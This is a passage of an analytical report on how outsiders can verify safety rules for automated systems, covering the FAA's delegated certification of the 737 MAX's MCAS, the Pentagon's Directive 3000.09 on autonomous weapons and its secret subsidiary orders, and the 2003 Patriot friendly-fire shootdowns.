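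The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. It didn't consider heavy delegation unsafe in itself, and most aviation authorities delegate some of their work. But the team believed that the FAA's involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The team also reported signs of undue pressure on members of the Boeing unit that did the delegated work. Members had to try to settle questions within the unit first, and had to send it a summary of any conversation with an FAA engineer.

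Some of the delegated checkers asked the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an adviser asked what would happen if the sensor data was faulty, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The House Transportation Committee found that a delegated checker had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 without relaying them to the FAA. The checking failed less from a lack of expertise than because the people who had it reported to the company whose design they were checking, and the FAA didn't hear their doubts.

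The US Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar view in the February 2021 report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The report found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in that process had still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

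Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. They're probably right about the process, although the Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned compliance with several individual rules. The House committee responded that if a compliant aircraft can crash twice in five months, the regulations need to be fixed. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the DOT Office of Inspector General, but the office still wasn't sure that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems inside Boeing's unit.

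### What a better document check would have caught

A better document check would have caught the outdated safety assessment. The reviewer needed only to compare the revision the assessment covered with the revision the aircraft carried. The joint review team found the mismatch during a few months of part-time work, though it knew from the crashes where to look. Boeing identified revisions by letter, but it lacked the other thing configuration control requires, a reliable link from a new revision to the safety papers that depended on the old one. Boeing recorded its assumptions in separate "coordination sheets", outside the database it used to track requirements, and the team saw no obvious mechanism for checking that the assumptions still held.

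Finding the mismatch might not have changed the design. Boeing would presumably have argued that high speed was still the critical case, and the FAA might have agreed. But the FAA would have known the larger figure and could have asked for a new analysis before certifying the aircraft.

The assumption about pilot reaction time would have passed an ordinary document check because it was written down and matched the FAA's guidance. Updating the safety assessment to 2.5 degrees wouldn't have corrected it, and the slow simulator run that cast doubt on it took place more than three years before the redesign. A stricter reviewer could have asked for the evidence behind the four seconds, as the Joint Authorities Technical Review wants the FAA to do for all such assumptions, and might then have learned of that run. But measuring how long ordinary crews take requires testing them without telling them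 which fault is coming. Boeing ran no such test for MCAS because nobody had marked it for extra scrutiny of how people would interact with it.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same fault occurred on the same aircraft with a different crew, which in effect tested the assumption that pilots would respond correctly. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out that they should cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance report didn't mention this remedy, so the next crew didn't learn about it. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that told pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed four months later. Weapons developers make a comparable assumption when they say that an operator will reject a wrong target, and a verifier would have to test it with ordinary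 operators under a realistic workload.

Better documents would not have made the reviewer independent, because the FAA could have delegated the better check to Boeing along with the rest. The problem seems to have continued after the crashes. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of pilot reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

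Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The chair of the House Transportation Committee (2021) urged the FAA to implement it "without delay". The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that act on the flight controls without a command from the crew, including how those systems can fail. It also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until the agency has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Both provisions address what went wrong with MCAS, but they still allow the FAA to delegate. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. That September it said Boeing could again issue some of the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had taken back that task in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787.

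## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the orders beneath it

American autonomous weapons have no outside regulator like the FAA, which could refuse to approve the 737 MAX even though Boeing's own staff did much of the checking. The Pentagon writes the rule, decides which weapons it covers, reviews them and can waive the review. The rule, *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It is public, but most of the lower-ranking orders that govern particular operations are secret.

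### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This design requirement doesn't oblige anyone to decide on each target. Suppose a commander sends out twenty munitions to search a valley for two hours and attack any rocket launcher they find. Each munition picks its own target and attacks without further human approval. The commander used judgment in choosing the valley, the two hours and the type of target, and the Pentagon could decide that this was the appropriate level.

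The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, reads the directive the same way. It explains that the requirement doesn't mean a weapon operates with a human "in the loop", meaning that a person has to act before the weapon attacks. Its *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and there is a reasonable argument for that. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners can study a bridge for weeks before attacking it, so no single standard of human involvement would suit both. Michael Horowitz, who had the job of updating the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022, similarly said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the current version was meant to adapt to new technologies.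 But without a definition, an outsider can hardly ever show that a weapon breaks the rule. A munition that nobody could confine to an area or switch off would presumably break it. In less extreme cases, the Pentagon decides what is appropriate case by case and doesn't publish its decisions.

Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it has to stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls have to make clear which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take by itself. A verifier on a test range could try to make a weapon break either rule.

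The directive sets no permitted failure rate like the 1 in 1,000 in Europe's drone rules. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, and it assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. If those thresholds exist, they aren't in the public text.

The directive excludes some systems, including mines, cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered cyber systems. The exclusion of non-weapons matters more as armed forces adopt software that suggests targets. This software doesn't fire anything, so the directive probably doesn't apply to it, even if an officer accepts every suggestion. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating a "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target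 to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding, unless its intended use is exempt.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior approval |
| --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no mode intended for autonomous use | Exempt |
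| Human-supervised weapon that defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks | Exempt if it targets only equipment |
| Human-supervised weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Exempt if it targets only equipment |
| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming | Exempt if it targets only equipment |
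| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that also has a semi-autonomous mode | Required twice |

An aircraft counts as equipment even when it has a crew, so the exemptions for air defence cover weapons that can kill people. Patriot missiles killed the crews of friendly aircraft in 2003.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the review before fielding. Before development, the officials check the design, the test plans, the risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests and training have shown the weapon performs as designed, that someone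 will monitor it for changes in its use and surroundings, and that the legal review is complete.

On paper this is a high standard of proof, because the reviewers must "verify" each point and can't just accept a declaration. But the reviewers work for the organisation that wants the weapon, and so do the members of the working group that supports them, who must all be federal employees or serving military personnel.

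The review also depends on the responsible armed service or agency submitting the weapon, which it must do if approval is necessary. The working group advises on whether approval is necessary, but only when asked. Human Rights Watch wanted more clarity about who makes that decision. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so "substantially" that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Boeing's engineers faced a similar judgment when they strengthened MCAS, and they decided that the existing safety assessment was sufficient.

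When the military need is urgent, any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Under a waiver, the weapon must still be designed to allow for human judgment, but no senior official verifies that it meets this requirement. The duty to conduct a legal review also seems to still apply, because it appears in another part of the directive.

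### From the law of war to the operator's manual

Suppose a spokesperson announces that a person confirms every target for the munitions in the valley. To find the source of that limit, an outsider would have to look through several levels of documents. The entries for the three lowest levels are hypothetical.

| Level | What it contains about this limit | Public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law of war | Attack only military targets and take precautions to spare civilians | Yes |
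| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons may attack without confirmation if senior officials approve | Yes, the 2023 version |
| Targeting doctrine | General procedures for choosing and approving targets | Only an outdated edition |
| Rules of engagement | In this region, an operator confirms each target | Mostly secret |
| Special instructions | Tonight, no attacks within 2 kilometres of the refugee camp | Usually secret |
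| Operator's manual | Set the mode switch to "confirm" and check the image before approving | Often restricted |

The law of war does not explicitly require a person to confirm each target, though states disagree about whether its other rules imply this. The directive doesn't require confirmation either. Doctrine describes how forces normally work, and commanders can depart from it when circumstances demand, so it is a poor source of firm prohibitions.

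In this example the limit comes entirely from the rules of engagement. Someone who had read only the public documents would conclude that the munitions may attack on their own, because American policy allows it, and wouldn't know that the rules for this operation forbid it. The spokesperson's announcement would be accurate only until the commander changed the rule, and no public document would show the change. Congress might not be told either, because the law that requires notice of changes to the directive doesn't cover the orders beneath it.

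The special instructions, which a commander issues for one operation, narrow the limit further by forbidding the munitions to attack near the camp, even if an operator confirms the target. The manual then gives soldiers the steps for following these rules. If it leaves out the mode switch, the crew may break the rules of engagement without knowing it.

A secret order can also appear to widen the rule. Suppose nobody has reviewed the munition's autonomous mode, but the deputy secretary has granted a waiver and the special instructions permit that mode for one night. The instructions don't override the directive, because the directive provides for waivers. Without the waiver, the same instructions would breach the directive, since commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. Footage of the attack would look the same in both cases, so to tell them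 apart a verifier would need the special instructions, the waiver and a record of the configuration that senior officials had approved.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling the public. Bloomberg News reviewed the document and described it in a June story that NDTV republished. The text isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it. The previous update dates from September 2024, and the newest public edition is from 2018.

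A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars and adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for complying with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide them.

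A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

The statement doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about what may happen in the future. But it rules out less than it seems to. "Critical operational decisions" isn't a term in the directive, and the decision to send munitions into a valley for two hours could count as one. The claim about selecting and striking targets is firmer, since a single counterexample would refute it, but what qualifies as a counterexample depends on what counts as an AI technology. The directive has exemptions for human-supervised weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, which suggests that the Pentagon has or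 wants such weapons.

Another official went further that month and told NOTUS that, according to the directive, American forces have always kept an operator in the loop when they use autonomous functions. The 2023 text contains no such statement, and it includes a process for approving weapons that don't need an operator in the loop. The official may have meant that American forces have always kept a person involved in practice, but outsiders would need engagement records to check that.

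### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policy instead. The directive requires a legal review for the purchase or modification of any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior approval.

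The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans lasers designed to blind people. They also ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. For an ordinary artillery shell, they can answer mostly from the design and test results.

An autonomous weapon is harder to review because its legality may depend on its software and on where it is used. A munition that reliably tells tanks from lorries in open desert may confuse them in a town. The lawyers could approve it for desert use only, but that condition protects nobody unless it also appears in the special instructions and the manual. If the developer later retrains the recognition software, the lawyers have to ask again how well it works.

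States rarely publish the results of their weapons reviews. Article 36 doesn't require them to, and the protocol has no body that collects or checks the reviews. The files may contain performance data and known weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. If a state disclosed that a weapon was approved only for use in deserts, an enemy could avoid it by operating elsewhere. Governments also tend to keep their lawyers' advice confidential. These are fair reasons to withhold technical details, but a state could still publish its method, the date of the review and the software version reviewed. A few states have at least described their procedures.

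If a state did confirm that a weapon had passed legal review, an outsider would learn that the state's lawyers considered some use of it lawful, but not which uses or whether operators kept to them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 that calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That may be plenty of time to review a net launcher, but it is less clearly enough for a weapon whose lawfulness depends on how its software behaves, unless the testers have already answered the difficult questions. The memo also allows interim approvals before the longer-term paperwork is finished, if tests point to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently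 unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had reissued his counter-drone guidance, so an outsider who relies on the September text should compare it with the corrected one.

### What Congress and the public receive

Congress gets more information than the public does, because three annual defence acts require the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about the directive and its use. The Congressional Research Service lists all three requirements, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces the newest in full.

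| Act and section | What the committees receive | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal year 2024, section 251 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal year 2025, section 1066 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| Fiscal year 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver, with its rationale, its expected duration and a description of the weapon | Within 30 days |

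The 2026 act also adds legal reviews to the annual reports. A waiver notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can attach a classified annex. The act requires the Pentagon to send the notice only to the committees, so being unclassified doesn't make it public. The public also can't read the targeting doctrine, although it is unclassified.

A committee could learn from these reports which weapons the Pentagon has approved and which reviews it has skipped, but it might not learn of a weapon that its developers had wrongly treated as exempt. The three duties also don't require the Pentagon to hand over engagement records or the rules of engagement, which a committee would need in order to check how crews use the weapons.

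No approval or waiver under the directive appears to be publicly known, though the clearest evidence is several years old. According to Human Rights Watch, the Congressional Research Service found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. At a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to say whether any had. That September, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders can't tell from this silence whether the Pentagon has approved weapons in secret, no weapon has ever needed approval, or developers have classed every weapon as exempt.

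Auditors have learned more by asking the people who build the systems. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance data or support tactical decisions.

According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said the requirements for their projects didn't align with the department's principles on responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

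The survey doesn't establish a breach of Directive 3000.09. Some of the projects were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and the principles come from a 2021 memo that Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished from a formal instruction. But the answers about monitoring are worrying because the directive requires a monitoring regime before any weapon can pass the second senior review. If the projects include such a weapon, someone will have to settle how to monitor it before it is fielded. The auditors also relied on what officials told them, so they could have missed serious problems that a project's own team hadn't noticed.

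### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also sets terms for the government's AI suppliers. Before the order, the directive had no fixed schedule for revision, and more than ten years passed between its first two versions.

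The memorandum describes the changes only in general terms. It calls for faster adoption of AI, fewer unnecessary barriers to deployment, and reliable, controllable systems that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed", which a human-supervised weapon could satisfy. It neither keeps nor removes the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". A classified annex is to cover sensitive matters, so some of the new policy may never be public. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

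As of early December 2026, there was no public text of an update, and seemingly no news report that the Pentagon had issued one. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) listed the Pentagon's next deadlines for autonomous warfare, which didn't include a new directive. This is weak evidence, because the memo concerned a planned military command. The Pentagon may have missed its September deadline, or it may have issued an update without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Outsiders can't establish whether the directive changed, or how.

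The defence committees should be able to tell, because the 2024 act required the Pentagon to notify them by 3 October if it issued the update on the last permitted day. Individual members may know less. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a June letter what was going into the update, and he hadn't received a reply when NOTUS reported on it.

The uncertainty also affects any document that refers to the directive, such as OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A reader has to find out whether the document refers to the 2023 text or to whatever version is in force. If it refers to the version in force, the reader may not be able to see the rule.

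In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for 2027 that would write the Pentagon's existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the process by reissuing its directive. The draft would require weapons to let people supervise them and intervene, to record the data and logic behind target selection, and to have a fail-safe for manual control. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

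The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still doesn't require a person to approve each attack. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* indicates that Congress had not yet settled the final act in October.

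## Patriot missiles in 2003: written rules and three attacks on friendly aircraft

The US Army fielded the Patriot air-defence system in 1984, almost thirty years before the Pentagon first issued a directive on autonomous weapons. Patriot has a mode in which it fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between those two incidents, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

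British and American investigators both concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules of engagement, so a verifier who checked only whether the crew had followed them would have found nothing wrong.

### How a battery classified a track and fired

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. A battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. When the radar picks up an object, the computer follows it as a "track" and uses its flight path and other characteristics to classify it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The battery also sends a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft with working equipment answers automatically. The computer counts a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

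*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the system's mode determines the operator's control over firing. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system won't fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight if there is time to notice the mistake. Soldiers can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents firing even in automatic mode.

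In the Pentagon's later terms, the first mode is roughly semi-autonomous and the second is human-supervised. But Hawley considers the automatic mode nearly all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. The mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defense system designed for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

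The Army originally instructed crews not to use the Patriot's automatic mode, but the system still had it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to that mode because Iraqi Scud missiles came in too fast for an operator to handle every step, and the Army then came to rely on it. The limit was only an instruction, and it lapsed without any change to the machine.

### The British Tornado, 22 March

By 2003, Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. However, a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

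Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no answer, so the crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado and killed both British airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, attributes the loss to a combination of causes.

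The programmers had based the classification criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

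Army doctrine taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but didn't sufficiently cover false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. If the crew that fired on the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The board also blamed "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the machine was making decisions. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace, and the board thought a better one would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado.

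The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its equipment for the encrypted form, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado didn't respond. The aircraft had passed a Mode 4 check on the ground, and a power failure that didn't trigger a cockpit warning most likely explains the lack of response. If that failure disabled both modes, loading the Mode 1 codes might not have saved the aircraft, but the board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

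The Tornado's crew had followed their procedures too. They flew at the published speed and height, but the planners had set these without taking the Patriot positions into account. There was a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew couldn't use it because they didn't know theirs was broken.

It remains unclear which mode the battery was in and how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence describes the crew as launching the missile but doesn't state the mode. It gives the crew about one minute to decide, whereas *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The two figures may start from different moments. A crew with a minute could perhaps have called its battalion, but a crew with 10 seconds could do little more than decide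 whether to trust the screen.

### The American F-16, 24 March

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. Central Command, the US headquarters for the war, said the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody (Fox News, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*).

The lock proves only that the radar was tracking the aircraft. It may also have been preparation for firing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described it. The Defense Science Board recorded the incident as an attack on a battery that the Americans believed was the enemy's. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) gave an unconfirmed account in which the Patriot crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody would have been at the console to stop a launch.

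The F-16 pilot wasn't the only one to have this problem. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that several allied aircrews had to manoeuvre and call for help to make a Patriot battery break its lock. A count of shootdowns leaves out these near misses, so it understates how often Patriot batteries misidentified friendly aircraft.

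### The American F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, two batteries and their command centre near Karbala all reported an incoming ballistic missile. Central Command found that each unit's report made the others more confident, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If the same fault affected all three, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

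The officer directing the battle at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The order therefore had the effect of an order to fire two missiles, and the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed. A verifier with a transcript of the order but no record of the mode switch couldn't have told that the order would start an attack.

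This crew may not have followed every rule. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's rewritten version of an NBC story, reports that investigators found violations of the procedure for obtaining launch status. The source is poor for such an important finding, but it is enough reason not to apply the conclusion about the Tornado crew to this case.

It is also unclear what the radar had detected. Central Command's summary states that operators mistook the jet for a missile but doesn't explain the error. Hawley writes that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the Patriot interceptor's seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. Postol, from outside the military, had suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that two similar radars tracking one target could create such false tracks.

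### Where each cause was visible

The causes lay in the rules, the settings and the circumstances of each day. The table shows the earliest place where a verifier with enough access could have found each one.

| Cause | Where it was visible |
| --- | --- |
| Self-defence rules allowed fire at a misclassified aircraft | Written rules, if read with the classification criteria |
| Crews learned to fire early and trust the system | Written doctrine and training material |
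| Return routes ignored Patriot positions | Written flight procedures, if compared with a map of the batteries |
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Software settings |
| Mode 1 codes were missing | Settings of that battery on that night |
| "Ready" meant "fire" | Mode and launcher settings, if read with the order |
| The battery lacked its communications equipment | Records of the event |
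| The Tornado's IFF was faulty | Records of the event, and then only by inference |

The rules of engagement let a Patriot battery defend itself against an anti-radiation missile, but the computer's settings determined what counted as one. Those settings included a friendly aircraft descending to land with broken identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. Someone could have read the rules carefully without discovering this.

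Asking the soldiers might not have helped either. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, described general knowledge of Patriot's start-up data and its effect on the air battle as "minimal". Units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan also hadn't shared information about the anomalies they saw.

Hawley found that operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying tracks, but that this information never made it into the crews' training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could. In *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said that joint tests in the early 1990s had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe.

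### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American Patriot batteries and 22 from coalition partners. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) gives 41 and 13. Both report about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi missiles that Patriot engaged.

With so few real targets, even a small error rate produces a large share of false alarms. Suppose the computer classified one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile:

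$$41{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 4$$

Even if the computer classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly, it would mistake four friendly aircraft for missiles. With nine real missiles, almost a third of the alarms would be false. A crew trained to trust every alarm would shoot at all four aircraft.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about 1 in 20,000. By the same calculation as for civil drones, testers would need about 60,000 flights without a shootdown to show that the rate was no higher, which is more than coalition aircraft flew in the whole campaign. Many of the 41,000 flights never came near a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher than the average.

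### Obeying the rules and protecting friendly aircraft

Ivor Caplin, a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement" (Caplin (2004)). The rules were meant to protect the battery from missiles without endangering allies, but the battery's crew killed two allies while following them.

Patriot also had to be under "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody defined the term clearly, and in practice it could mean little more than having "a warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. As with the 737 MAX's pilots, only an unannounced test could show whether the soldier at the console would reject a false alarm.

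*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes an unplanned version of that test on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown. About 100 miles to the south, another Patriot crew saw White's lead aircraft appear as a ballistic missile and received orders to launch. The officers waited to check the flight data, and that delay saved the aircraft. This account relies on unnamed sources, so it is less certain than the findings about the Tornado.

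### What investigators, allies and journalists could obtain

American military investigators could question the crews and examine the batteries. The Defense Science Board's task force, whose full report is secret, didn't run its own field investigation, but it received briefings from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. An official from the Army office responsible for the programme gave five of the first seven briefings and was also the task force's government adviser. Even with this access, there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", the Defense Science Board wrote.

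Missing recordings may be part of the reason. Riggs reported that none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 was working, and that soldiers had long complained about breakdowns. The task force didn't publish a finding on that claim. If the claim is true, even full access could not have recovered the data, and investigators had to rely more on memory.

The British government had lost an aircraft and two airmen to a close ally, which gave it far better access than most foreign governments would get. The board had the wreckage, the Tornado's data recorder and statements from American witnesses, and it learned how Patriot's criteria worked and which codes the battery had loaded. The Ministry of Defence thanked the US Army for its help. But according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*, the inquiry took 12 months, partly because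 the British had difficulty getting American technical data in a compatible format. The board couldn't order changes to Patriot, so it recommended that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did.

Riggs was with a Patriot unit before the shootdowns, so he had first-hand observations that the official inquiries lacked. He watched false missile tracks appear on the unit's screens, and once saw a Raytheon employee run into the operations centre shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly fired on an F/A-18. The rules for embedded reporters barred Riggs from publishing this at the time. He had left the battery before it shot White down, so he had to reconstruct that engagement from sources, who weren't always right. They told him the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, but the British board established that the symbol was for an anti-radiation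 missile.

Everyone else had to wait more than 20 months for Central Command to release its summary on the 2003 F/A-18 incident. In a similar incident in December 2024, the USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that it had identified as a cruise missile. The Navy later released an investigation report, as described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

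### Disputed findings

In May 2004 the US and British governments published different explanations of the Tornado shootdown. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the IFF had failed but also blamed Patriot's criteria, rules and training. The British explanation is more useful because IFF sets sometimes fail and a safe procedure has to allow for that. The board also cleared the Tornado's navigator of switching the IFF off, after news stories suggested that the crew never turned it on.

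In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the "ready" order, because he hadn't aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley said the board was judging in hindsight and thought the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any discipline. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he has a reason to blame the system, but the Defense Science Board also criticised the reliance on automation.

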